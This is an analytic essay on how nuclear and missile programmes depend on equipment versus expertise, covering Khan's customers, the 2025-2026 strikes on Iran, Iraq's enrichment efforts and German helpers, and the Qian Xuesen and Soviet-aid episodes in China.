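Libya had no working plant six years after its first purchase, but neither did Iran, which was buying more machines from Khan in the seventh year. Time therefore explains more of Libya's failure than it first seems to. Still, Iran spent its early years testing and breaking centrifuges, while Libya left most of its own unused. North Korea apparently moved faster than Iran, with better-trained nuclear staff and a government that probably gave the work higher priority.

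Iran and North Korea both had advantages over Libya in staff, industry and time, so three cases cannot show how much each factor contributed. None of the customers got a quick result. Even North Korea, the best prepared, needed most of a decade. All three needed the equipment, but learning to use and copy it was the slow part, and Khan could sell little of that skill.

### The attacks on Iran

By June 2025 Iran was enriching uranium at three known plants. Murphy (2026) explains in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* that uranium enriched to 60 per cent is only a short step from the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer. The IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, and American intelligence agencies thought Iran had stopped developing a warhead in 2003. Israel and some experts believed it had secretly continued parts of that effort.

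Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, arguing that Iran was getting too close to a bomb, and the United States joined on 22 June. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged all three plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections might restart, but Iran cancelled that agreement in November.

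American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva in February 2026. On 28 February, two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a much broader campaign than in 2025, against Iran's leaders, armed forces and missile factories as well as what remained of its nuclear programme. The attacks on the nuclear programme concentrated on sites for developing and making weapons. A truce began on 7 April, but there is still no settlement. In October Vice President JD Vance demanded a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity. In November, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026), President Donald Trump said there was no need for a nuclear deal, and Iranian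 officials refused to send their enriched uranium abroad.

### What survives of the equipment and the uranium

The Institute for Science and International Security, which Albright founded and runs, is the most detailed independent source on the damage. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reported the institute's finding that the attacks had disabled nearly all the machines at the known plants. Iran International quoted Albright as saying in June 2026 that Iran was not enriching at all and that only "remnants" of its centrifuge programme were left. He and his colleagues had found no sign of rebuilding at the damaged plants.

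The count of 22,000 covers only installed machines. Since February 2021 the IAEA has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, so Iran had more than four years before the attacks to build machines that inspectors did not count. Iran may have no centrifuges in storage, or it may have several thousand.

Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, in central Iran. In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

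The uranium matters most because years of enrichment work have already gone into it. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on the day of the first attack. Of this, 440.9 kilograms were enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. The IAEA believes that much of the 60 per cent material was in the Isfahan tunnels, and early in 2026 it saw regular traffic at their entrance in satellite images, but it has not been able to check. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only Iranian site the agency inspected between August and November 2026 was the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

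On 6 December 2026, i24NEWS's *CIA chief* (2026) reported that the CIA director said the United States knows exactly where the uranium is. Even if that is true, knowing where it is does not remove it, and the IAEA cannot confirm its location or amount until its inspectors return.

| Who made the estimate | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | Before June 2025 | Three to six months to build a bomb |
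| US Defense Intelligence Agency | June 2025 | Programme set back by "maybe a few months" |
| CIA | After the June 2025 attacks | At least 12 to 24 months to build a first warhead |
| US intelligence agencies | Summer 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | Nine months to a year to build a bomb |
| Institute for Science and International Security | May 2026 | Low chance of success even within one to two years |

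The joint American estimates come from anonymous officials in the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). The early military estimate appears in the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, and the CIA's in a Polish analysis, PISM's *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium*. Some of the figures measure how far the programme was set back, and others how long Iran would need to build a bomb.

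The disagreement is partly about which input now limits Iran. Most American officials who spoke to reporters stressed the uranium. If Iran still has it and a modest number of working centrifuges, it has already done the longest part of the work. The Institute puts more weight on the later steps of turning material into a weapon. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) summarises the Institute's finding that the 2026 attacks destroyed at least six nuclear-related sites, along with equipment needed for the final stages of building a bomb, and killed people needed for that work. Satellite images can show that buildings are gone but are poor evidence about people and portable equipment, so the Institute seems too confident about a two-year period. The American estimate's weakness is that it did not change after a second campaign that hit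 weapons sites, perhaps because the analysts had little new information from inside Iran.

### What survives of the expertise

Israel set out to destroy expertise as well as equipment. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12 Day War* profiles eleven scientists whom Israel killed in June 2025, all linked to SPND, the military research organisation that took over from Iran's earlier warhead programme. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* cites an Israeli ambassador who put the number killed at 14 or more. SPND's head died in the 2026 attacks. Israel also destroyed a copy of Iran's archive of weapons research, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *'This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different'*. Iran may have other copies.

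Albright told reporters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". The list of the dead suggests that the loss was uneven. Six of the eleven were experts in explosives, and others specialised in computer simulation or in testing weapon components. Only two had worked on centrifuges, and their work was theoretical. Iran has made centrifuges for about twenty years in many workshops, with a large staff of engineers and technicians, most of whom are probably still alive. Iran's skill in enriching uranium has therefore probably survived the attacks better than its skill in designing a weapon. If so, Iran could rebuild its plants from its own knowledge, given time, money and a site that is not attacked.

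The loss of weapons designers may last longer. The eleven scientists were 60 on average, so they were in their late thirties when the organised warhead effort stopped in 2003. They belonged to the last generation that had done the work as part of a full programme. The Institute argues that the killings were also meant to frighten younger people away from such work. The killings of 2010 to 2012 had no such visible effect on enrichment, but there were far fewer of them.

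Iran may replace the dead scientists quickly if they had already trained successors, which the programme had good reason to arrange after losing Fakhrizadeh in 2020. If they had not, the gap could last for years. American weapons designers thought a newcomer needed five years to learn the work, even with experienced colleagues to learn from.

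## Iraq: a programme built with foreign help, then stripped of its equipment

It is too early to know what Iran's engineers will do without their plants, but investigators have traced what happened to Iraq's engineers in the twelve years after they lost theirs in 1991. Before the Gulf War, Iraq had spent more than a billion dollars on at least five methods of enriching uranium. Its own scientists developed one method largely from published work, and German engineers travelled to Baghdad to help with another.

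### The reactor that Israel destroyed

Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection. In 1976 it bought a large research reactor from France. Israel believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for weapons, and bombed it on 7 June 1981, shortly before the reactor was due to start operating. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, reports that Iraq tried and failed to buy a replacement, then decided to enrich uranium in secret.

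Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who ran the enrichment work, later told inspectors that the raid had been a good catalyst and that the programme could not have gone ahead without it. He had an obvious reason to blame Israel, and Iraqi scientists had been studying enrichment before the raid. But the French reactor would have run under inspection, and nobody outside Iraq could inspect the programme that followed. Ten years after the raid, Iraq still had not made its own bomb material. The raid may therefore have delayed an Iraqi bomb while making the next attempt harder to detect.

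### Enrichment from published papers

During the Second World War the United States enriched uranium with a descendant of Lawrence's cyclotron. The machine sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the lighter and heavier atoms land in different places. This electromagnetic method supplied uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The United States later turned to cheaper methods and declassified much of the technology.

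In 1981 Iraqi evaluators judged the centrifuge too difficult and chose the electromagnetic method. The open literature covered this method well, Iraqi workshops could build the first machines, and export lists did not include the main equipment. It also suited inexperienced engineers because it had no parts that spun at high speed. The evaluators knew it would take a long time to develop, need a large workforce and waste a great deal of uranium.

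Iraqis did this work, but many of them had studied in Europe or the United States. Jaffar had trained in Britain and worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The programme therefore fits Carrigan's finding that returning students mattered more than hired foreigners. Albright considers some features of the Iraqi machines, particularly the magnets, more advanced than in the American originals.

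Progress was still slow. The programme first separated uranium in January 1986, and in 1987 a Yugoslav company contracted to build a full-scale plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Iraq planned to install 90 machines there and had installed eight when war began. In November 1990, their best month, the eight machines worked at about 5 per cent of the planned rate. The entire electromagnetic effort produced about 1.3 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium and almost nothing close to weapon grade. Albright took these figures from Iraqi records, including monthly reports that inspectors seized in 1991. These records are better evidence than Jaffar's claim to inspectors that summer that his system was, or would soon be, superior to the American one.

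In 1989 the programme briefly made a few grams of more highly enriched uranium. Khidhir Hamza, a senior official who later left Iraq, called this a trick to quiet Jaffar's critics. The production records fit his explanation, because the higher enrichment appears only in one short period.

The machines broke down constantly, partly because Iraqi factories made some of the components badly. Iraq was also building a twin plant at Ash Sharqat and had meant to start it at about the same time as Tarmiya, but it could not train enough operators for both. Albright thinks the engineers would eventually have solved their problems. He estimates that Tarmiya could not have made enough uranium for a first bomb before mid-1993, and probably not until a year or two after that, unless Iraq had first obtained partly enriched uranium to feed it. The Iraqis had learned how to design the machine from published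 papers, but they needed practice to keep dozens of machines running.

Outsiders missed all of this. The IAEA recalls that the press had speculated for years about secret Iraqi activities but that nobody had hard information. When its inspectors first went in, they were looking for a centrifuge programme.

### German engineers and the centrifuge

Iraq did not begin centrifuge work until 1987. That August a group under Mahdi Ubeidy, which had failed to make gaseous diffusion work, left Jaffar's organisation and came under Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran the weapons factories. Inspectors attributed the split mainly to a personal quarrel and to the group's doubts about the electromagnetic method. Hamza said Ubeidy had boasted to Kamel of results he could not produce and then blamed Jaffar. The move gave Ubeidy access to the German businessmen supplying Kamel's missile programme.

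The fullest account of their help is exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a 2003 case study from Albright's institute. It draws on court records and interviews with Iraqis and Germans. According to the study, the group started from an old published design by Jesse Beams, while Kemp says it started from Zippe's reports. By early 1988 the Iraqis were having trouble making the parts and running the test machines.

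They turned to H+H Metalform, a German machine-tool company in which an Iraqi trading firm owned a half share. Its owners knew little about centrifuges but found people who did among the current and former employees of MAN New Technology, a German company that had developed centrifuges for Urenco.

| Who | Background | What they gave Iraq | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter Busse | Had run the making of centrifuge parts at MAN; retired and working as a consultant | Manufacturing advice and an introduction to Stemmler | Died before the full story came out |
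| Bruno Stemmler | Physical chemist at MAN, bitter about his pay and treatment | Classified drawings and reports, and long technical discussions | Died around 1995, never tried |
| Karl Heinz Schaab | Technician at MAN until 1982, then owner of a small firm | More documents, parts, test equipment and hands-on assembly | Convicted in 1993 and again, of treason, in 1999 |
| Managers of H+H Metalform | Machine-tool makers in search of business | Machine tools, introductions and travel arrangements | Convicted in 1994 over conventional arms and missiles |

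Stemmler first flew to Baghdad with Busse in August 1988, carrying a thick stack of classified papers on a much better machine than the one Iraq had been trying to build. Iraqi officials later said this visit had "provided a clear road". They rated the drawings and documents as his most important contribution, above his advice. He also helped in person by fixing a fault in the vacuum system of a test machine. The repair was simple for him, but the fault had been holding up their work. Even his wrong or incomplete answers helped them analyse their problems.

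The Iraqis also credited their own earlier failures, telling interviewers that without their experience with the older machine the new designs "might have looked strange". The drawings were valuable to them partly because they had already spent a year trying to make a centrifuge work.

Schaab supplied practical skill. In April 1990 he spent several evenings in an Iraqi laboratory, assembling test equipment and a rotor, the part that spins, with the local staff. They tried the rotor in a test stand that the Iraqis had built, but the stand leaked, the rotor reached only half the intended speed, and an abrupt shutdown damaged it. According to exportcontrols.info, Schaab thought that Iraq had scientists who understood the theory and workers who could run a machine tool, but lacked the technicians in between, who turn a design into a series of workshop steps. He was describing his own job, so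 he may have exaggerated its importance, but Iraq's trouble with precision parts had begun before he arrived.

By June 1990, 22 months after Stemmler's first visit, Iraq had built two centrifuges of the better type and tested one with uranium gas, according to *Nuclear*, a volume of the 2004 report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Ubeidy credited the speed to the intelligence of four Iraqis, including himself, though he added that they had needed two and a half years to understand the foreign design. The Iraq Survey Group thought he underrated the Germans.

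Kemp found that independent programmes took about two years on average to develop a basic centrifuge, which casts doubt on how much time the Germans saved Iraq. By the start of the war in January 1991, Iraq had been working on centrifuges for more than 40 months, with lavish help, and was only close to being able to build and run one with confidence. Like Pakistan, it had chosen a more demanding machine than it needed. But it was also trying to build a factory at the same time, and it had struggled to make even the simpler machine. Iraq probably could not have built its chosen design without German help, but it is much less certain that developing a simple design of its own would have taken longer.

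In late 1988 Ubeidy's group decided to order equipment for a centrifuge factory before it had a working prototype, because waiting would have given foreign intelligence agencies more time to interfere. The factory was to make at least 1,000 centrifuges a year. German and British firms were working on its buildings, and both contracts were well behind schedule by 1990.

German controls on the people involved were weak. Some of Stemmler's colleagues at MAN knew by September 1988 that he was helping an Arab country with centrifuges. In July 1989 the police questioned Stemmler, Busse and one of H+H's owners for a day, then released them without charge, and the work continued.

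### What the 1990 embargo cut off

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United Nations imposed a trade embargo, which stopped the delivery of a Swiss machine for making rotors. Schaab had planned to program it in Iraq himself, which might have taken a month, and the contract also included several months of training. The embargo therefore blocked both the machine and the instruction that would have made it useful. The manufacturer could not collect payment until it delivered, so it tried to send the machine by an indirect route. The machine got as far as a warehouse in Jordan, where inspectors found it in 1995. War began less than six months after the embargo, too soon to measure how much the embargo alone would have delayed Iraq.

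| | Electromagnetic method | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Development began | 1982 | 1987 |
| Main source of knowledge | Published American work and scientists trained abroad | Classified German documents and visiting engineers |
| Position in January 1991 | 8 of 90 planned machines installed at Tarmiya, running badly | A single machine running in a test stand |
| Enough uranium for a first bomb | Mid-1993 at the earliest, probably later | Still a few years away |
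| Foreign knowledge of it | None | Known to exist, but its main sites were not |

Outsiders missed the route that had less foreign help. Jaffar's programme had few foreign advisers who could reveal it, whereas Stemmler's approaches to his colleagues had alerted the German police.

In August 1990 Iraq also tried to bypass both routes. Its leaders ordered a crash programme to make one bomb within six months from highly enriched fuel that Iraq already held for its research reactors, under IAEA inspection. Most of the enrichment was already done, but the remaining steps had put the project several months behind by January 1991. Iraq had not learned to link centrifuges together to enrich the fuel further, had trouble recovering the uranium, and had not finished the weapon design. Albright thinks that a device was unlikely before the summer or the end of 1991, and that a warhead for a missile would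 have taken much longer.

### What the German courts decided

In 1994 a German court convicted senior H+H officials of breaking export laws on conventional arms and missiles. Prosecutors learned the details of their centrifuge work a year or two later but brought no further charges. Schaab was convicted in 1993 of exporting centrifuge rotors, which the authorities treated as a minor offence.

The case against him grew after August 1995, when Iraq disclosed how much he had done. He fled to Brazil in July 1996 and spent 15 months in jail before the Brazilian Supreme Court refused to extradite him. In September 1998 he returned to Germany voluntarily, and the government charged him with treason the following year. The prosecutor wanted the charge to cover all the secrets and components he had supplied, but the court narrowed it to a set of documents on a centrifuge more advanced than the one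 Iraq was building.

According to exportcontrols.info, the court found that these documents had considerable technical value for Iraq and created a real threat that it would make weapon-grade uranium, but that they did not alone contain enough knowledge to develop and manufacture such a centrifuge. That is close to MacKenzie and Spinardi's view of weapon designs. But Schaab had pleaded guilty, so neither side had much reason to test the finding, and the treason charge covered only papers, so the court never had to assess his evening work in the laboratory. Because Busse and Stemmler had died, no court assessed their advice either.

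The court sentenced Schaab to five years, but he served no more time because the judges counted each month he had spent in a harsh Brazilian jail as three. He paid 80,000 marks in fines and fees. His company had received about a million marks from Iraq.

### Finding and destroying the equipment

The American-led bombing of January and February 1991 wrecked the electromagnetic plants and many other nuclear buildings. It missed the centrifuge research centre and the unfinished centrifuge factory because the attackers did not know about them. In April the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare everything nuclear and told the IAEA to remove or destroy whatever could be used in a weapons programme.

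Iraq's first declaration left out every enrichment plant, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists digest of the agency's reports. Iraq was then trying to hide as much as possible, according to the IAEA Bulletin. Iraqis buried the electromagnetic enrichment equipment, dug it up and drove it from site to site. When inspectors found it at a military camp, guards held them at the front gate while a convoy left by the back. The inspectors photographed the trucks, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. In July Iraq admitted that the programme existed. That September inspectors seized papers that exposed the weapon-design centre at Al Atheer, but Iraqi officials took most of the papers back for about six hours and removed the files on weapon design.

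The inspectors then blew up more than 50,000 square metres of buildings and destroyed or disabled over 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tons of special metals. They had finished most of this by November 1992, and by February 1994 they had taken all known weapon-usable uranium and plutonium out of the country. Afterwards they monitored Iraqi industry with unannounced visits and environmental samples. The inspectors removed far more of the programme than the bombing had, including parts the bombers never knew about.

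### What Kamel's defection revealed

In August 1995 Kamel fled to Jordan. Iraq, expecting him to talk, handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents and enough of one special material for more than 1,000 centrifuges. Inspectors learned only then of the crash programme, the full importance of the centrifuge centre and the extent of the German help. In four years of unusually intrusive inspections, they had found most of the equipment but missed much of what Iraq had learned and planned.

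The disclosures also showed that Iraq had kept many of its expert teams together, in what one inspector called "unreal career fields". From 1992 Kamel had moved the nuclear staff into military and industrial companies, often as whole groups, with the chemists in one company and the materials scientists in another. A scientist from the old programme told the Iraq Survey Group that this was meant to keep the teams ready for a new one. The Survey Group found no clear proof of that motive, since Iraq also needed engineers to rebuild power stations and factories.

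Even after 1995, Iraq did not give everything up. Ubeidy had hidden centrifuge components and a complete set of workable blueprints at his home. By his account, Kamel approved this in 1991, Saddam's son Qusay confirmed it in 1992, and nobody mentioned it to him again. A former colleague doubted that anyone had ordered him to keep the items. Ubeidy handed them to American forces in 2003.

The IAEA reported in 1997 that it saw no sign that Iraq still had the physical capability to make useful amounts of bomb material. It also warned that the experienced staff were still in Iraq, which some outsiders considered the greater danger. The CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. Albright wrote that their knowledge would let Iraq restart the programme at fairly short notice.

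### The argument over aluminium tubes

The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and for four years foreign governments had little information from inside Iraq. In 2001 American and Australian intelligence learned that an Iraqi buyer had ordered 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from a factory in China. Jordan seized the first container, of about 2,000 tubes, and the CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges and that the size of the order indicated a plant with tens of thousands of machines (Albright 2003, *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*).

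Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy doubted this as soon as they heard the details. They thought the tubes were more likely to be for short-range artillery rockets, which Iraq had declared it was making. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies settled the matter by majority vote. About ten agencies had one vote each, though most had no expertise in centrifuges, and only the Energy and State Departments dissented. A standing committee of nuclear scientists that normally advised on such questions never examined the tubes. Senior officials had already taken a public position. On 8 September Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, had said that the tubes were "really only suited for nuclear weapons programs".

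Inspectors returned in November 2002. In March 2003 their director general told the Security Council, in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. The Iraq Survey Group also traced the tubes to the rocket programme. But it found that some witnesses contradicted one another and that Iraq later made its own tubes to looser standards, which raised the question of why the imported ones had to be so precise.

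The CIA had inferred a centrifuge programme from a purchase of tubes, but a new centrifuge would also have needed designers. Ubeidy told the Iraq Survey Group that only four Iraqis could even have judged whether the tubes were suitable, and that two of them had left the country years earlier. He was in American hands and had a strong reason to deny a programme, but another former centrifuge official gave a similar account of the lack of expertise.

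### How the skill decayed

The Iraq Survey Group's report, known as the Duelfer Report, found that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that the ability to restart it had decayed steadily since. Many of the group's witnesses were prisoners or former officials with reasons to lie, and looters had stripped some sites before investigators reached them. But the IAEA had reached much the same conclusion from its own inspections before the invasion.

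Iraq lost some of its expertise because people left. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) reported that less than a third of the old centrifuge staff still worked in the company that had succeeded their group, and that the core of expertise had largely broken up. Others stayed but did different work for a decade. Iraqi factories also deteriorated, because foreign technicians and skilled Iraqis had left and nobody properly maintained the more sophisticated machines.

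The government tried to prevent this. It barred nuclear scientists from leaving their jobs or the country, and raised their pay once oil revenue began to recover in the late 1990s. It also funded university research, and the number of university projects sponsored by the military industries rose from about 40 in 1997 to about 3,200 in 2002. Saddam called the former nuclear staff "my people" and ordered the atomic energy commission to keep its scientists together so they would be available for new projects.

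One of those projects shows how hard it was to preserve weapons skills without weapons work. Khalid Said, who had led bomb design before 1991, ran a project to shoot down aircraft with an electric gun. The gun involved some of the same physics as a bomb, and Said wanted the work to train a new generation of scientists. Amir al-Sadi, a senior adviser to Saddam, dismissed it as a worthless idea thought up to get money. He also said that younger scientists could no longer tell testing an idea from producing something that worked. The Iraq Survey Group could not connect the gun to a weapons programme.

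Iraq's centrifuge documents lasted better than its skills. Ubeidy's blueprints were as usable in 2003 as in 1991, but most of the people who had learned to read them with Stemmler and Schaab had gone elsewhere. A recent centrifuge team in Iran, by contrast, has had years of continuous practice.

### Why Iraq did not rebuild

Iraq does not seem to have tried to rebuild its programme, so its failure to do so does not prove that a country loses its ability when it loses its equipment. Its reasons for not trying matter as much as the programme's decay.

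Inspection is a good explanation for why Iraq did not restart its nuclear programme in the years up to 1998. Inspectors removed the plants and the bomb material, and any new plant would have risked discovery. Albright regarded the monitoring as a powerful deterrent while it lasted. But inspectors were absent from December 1998 to November 2002, when Iraq had more money and Saddam was taking a new interest in his nuclear scientists. Neither the IAEA nor the Iraq Survey Group found any sign that he restarted the programme in that period. Fear that the inspectors might return could account for some of this, but probably not all.

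Sanctions, still in force in those years, limited what Iraq could buy and kept away foreign specialists like those who had rescued the centrifuge programme in 1988. Enforcement was incomplete, as the order for tubes shows, and Iraq managed to buy new machine tools for its atomic energy commission. The political effect of the sanctions was probably greater. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam's first aim was to end them and that his nuclear ambitions came second, so a secret plant would have put his main goal at risk.

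The third possibility is that Saddam had changed his mind. Iraq secretly destroyed its banned weapons in the summer of 1991 and soon disbanded the programmes, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. In August 1995 Saddam ordered officials to cooperate fully with inspectors. When the head of the atomic energy commission asked for his former scientists back in 2001, Saddam refused because the military industries needed them. Iraq kept hiding nuclear documents until at least 1995, which is hard to reconcile with having given up the programme completely. However, a government can easily hide documents to keep an option open without doing anything to use it.

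Some senior Iraqis, including members of Saddam's inner circle, told the Iraq Survey Group that they assumed he would restart the programme once sanctions ended. If they were right, his change of mind was real but conditional, and outside pressure had produced it. That makes it hard to treat intent as a rival to the other two explanations. However, Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in an article also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq had little to gain from either admission or denial, because new admissions made the lifting of sanctions less likely and continued denials kept them in place. The hope of relief should therefore have been a weaker reason for restraint by the late 1990s. Fear of another attack and the difficulty of starting again from almost nothing may have mattered more by then.

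The loss of equipment probably mattered because, to make bomb material, Iraq would have had to redevelop its manufacturing, build thousands of centrifuges, learn to run them together and produce tons of uranium gas. An earlier CIA estimate gave Iraq five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb if both sanctions and inspections ended, but that estimate was based on a workforce that was still largely in place. The blueprints still existed in 2003, but Iraq would have needed new machines, a new generation of technicians and, most likely, more foreign experts like Stemmler and Schaab.

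## Acting on people: China's expelled rocket scientist and Soviet experts after 1991

After 1991, inspectors destroyed Iraq's equipment but left its engineers in place. In other cases, governments have acted on the experts themselves. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a founder of American rocketry, to China. In 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers from China. After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments paid its weapons scientists to do civilian work in their own countries.

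### The expulsion of Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, known in America as Tsien Hsue-shen, took a master's degree at MIT and moved to the California Institute of Technology in 1936. There he worked on rockets with fellow students and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Caltech's *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*. *China's space development history* (Erickson, 2014) reports that he advised the US Army Air Forces, held the temporary rank of colonel, and questioned Wernher von Braun about the V-2.

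In 1950 the FBI accused Qian of having been a communist, and he lost his security clearance. Furious, he decided to go back to China, but the US government refused to let him leave. According to the Linda Hall Library, he spent the next five years effectively under house arrest, though he could still teach. Immigration officials never found documentary proof against him, and Seton Hall University's account concludes that he was probably not a communist. In September 1955 the United States deported him in a secret exchange for American prisoners in China. Premier Zhou Enlai later said that getting Qian back had by itself made years of talks with the Americans worthwhile.

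Any secrets Qian knew were less valuable after his five years without a clearance. A 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency briefing nevertheless stated that he had taken the technology of the Titan, an American intercontinental missile, to China. Aftergood (2008) pointed out in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel* that this is impossible, because the first Titan development contract dates from October 1955, the month after he left.

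China wanted other things from him that had not gone out of date. In February 1956 he sent its leaders a plan for an aviation and missile industry, and that October he became director of a new missile academy. Erickson, drawing on a biography by Iris Chang, credits him with driving his staff hard, teaching them the theory they needed, improving management and choosing the technical direction. A former subordinate remembered his influence with Mao Zedong and Zhou more than his engineering, saying, "He got us the funding."

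The United States had therefore held Qian until his secrets were dated and then handed his skills to a hostile government. He had decided to leave only after losing his clearance, so the original accusation probably did the United States more harm than the loss of his secrets would have. China would have gained some expertise anyway, since about a hundred other Western-trained specialists returned around the same time.

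### Soviet help for China, and its end

China asked the Soviet Union for missile help in August 1956. Moscow offered to train 50 students and send a few teachers, which left Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the programme, "very disappointed". *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) quotes a Chinese report from that October, which estimated that on these terms China would need at least seven or eight years before it could begin developing and producing missiles. Qian was already running the missile academy, so the estimate shows roughly how long Chinese officials expected to need with him but without much Soviet help. However, they wanted more aid, so they had reason to give a pessimistic estimate.

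Soviet policy changed in 1957, after Mao backed Nikita Khrushchev when rivals tried and failed to remove him as Soviet leader. Shen and Xia argue that Khrushchev was repaying Mao when he agreed that October to help China build nuclear weapons and missiles. R-2 missiles, the longer-range successor to the Soviet copy of the V-2, arrived in December, and 103 Soviet specialists came to teach Chinese troops to operate them. By July 1958 the specialists and their first pupils had trained 1,357 people. Qian told the soldiers that the missile was outdated but would help China avoid detours.

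For China's bomb programme, the Soviet Union promised uranium enrichment equipment and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints. It had already supplied a research reactor and a cyclotron. According to Russian sources, there were 640 Soviet nuclear specialists in China, while a former Chinese vice minister remembered more than 1,000. Moscow allowed those who lectured on the bomb to describe only the 1951 design, and each could cover only the part he had worked on.

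The alliance soon soured. In the summer of 1958 China shelled islands held by the rival government on Taiwan without telling Moscow first. It also stalled when Soviet engineers asked to examine an unexploded American missile, and eventually sent it with a crucial part missing. The teaching model of the bomb sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for months. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it would not send the model for now, because of talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests. It assured the Chinese that this would not hold them up, since they would not need the bomb data until they had made fissile material, which would take at least two more years.

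In the summer of 1960 Moscow withdrew all its advisers. The last nuclear specialists were gone by 23 August, taking important blueprints with them, though a few left documents behind for their Chinese colleagues.

| | Missiles | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Leading scientist trained in the West | Qian Xuesen | Qian Sanqiang, a physicist trained in Paris |
| Main Soviet help | Sample missiles, blueprints and about 100 specialists | Reactor, cyclotron, plant equipment and at least 640 specialists |
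| Position when the advisers left | Chinese-made copy of the R-2 nearly ready | 9 of 30 promised projects complete |
| What followed | Copy flown in November 1960; own design failed in 1962 and flew in June 1964 | First test on 16 October 1964 |

Missile work hardly paused, and China launched a Soviet R-2 with Chinese-made propellant seventeen days after the last advisers left. The nuclear programme suffered more. Nine of its projects shut down because they lacked Soviet equipment and materials, and Chinese engineers often had to restart others from scratch. The specialists installing equipment at the Lanzhou enrichment plant left in July 1960, but the plant later supplied uranium for China's first bomb.

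Shen and Xia do not estimate the delay, but the Soviet letter of 1959 suggests an upper limit. If China needed at least two years to make fissile material with full Soviet help, it could not have had a bomb before mid-1961. It tested one a little over three years later. The withdrawal probably delayed the bomb by less than that, because the mid-1961 date was optimistic and because the Great Leap Forward (Mao's disastrous industrial campaign) and the famine that followed disrupted work across the country in those years.

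China kept what the Soviet advisers had taught after Moscow withdrew them. About 260 Chinese had gained experience in nuclear engineering and design through the Soviet programme, and others had worked at Dubna. A secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing later called the refusal to deliver the bomb model a blunder, because it came too late to stop China and gave up Moscow's leverage. American intelligence also overestimated how much the loss of Soviet help would hinder China. The CIA later attributed its misjudgments to underestimating China's skill and determination to proceed without that help.

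### Separating Qian's part from Soviet aid

The missile programme had Qian Xuesen and Soviet advisers at the same time, so its record alone cannot separate their effects. The nuclear programme is a useful comparison, because Erickson finds that Qian Xuesen played no decisive part in it. It succeeded with Soviet help and returning scientists, chief among them Qian Sanqiang, who had spent over a decade with Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie, according to the Nuclear Museum. China's aircraft industry also had Soviet help but fared much worse, partly because it lacked the missile programme's political protection. Qian Xuesen was partly responsible for that protection, since he helped persuade the leadership to put missiles ahead of aircraft.

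His engineering contribution is harder to see. In 1960, after he had directed the missile academy for four years, its staff still did not know how to design a whole rocket, and their first attempt failed in March 1962 because of flaws in the general design. Qian was an aerodynamicist, and the staff had learned to make parts by copying Soviet missiles without fully understanding how the parts worked together. They learned this from the failure, along with the need for proper ground tests, and all eight flights in 1964 and 1965 succeeded.

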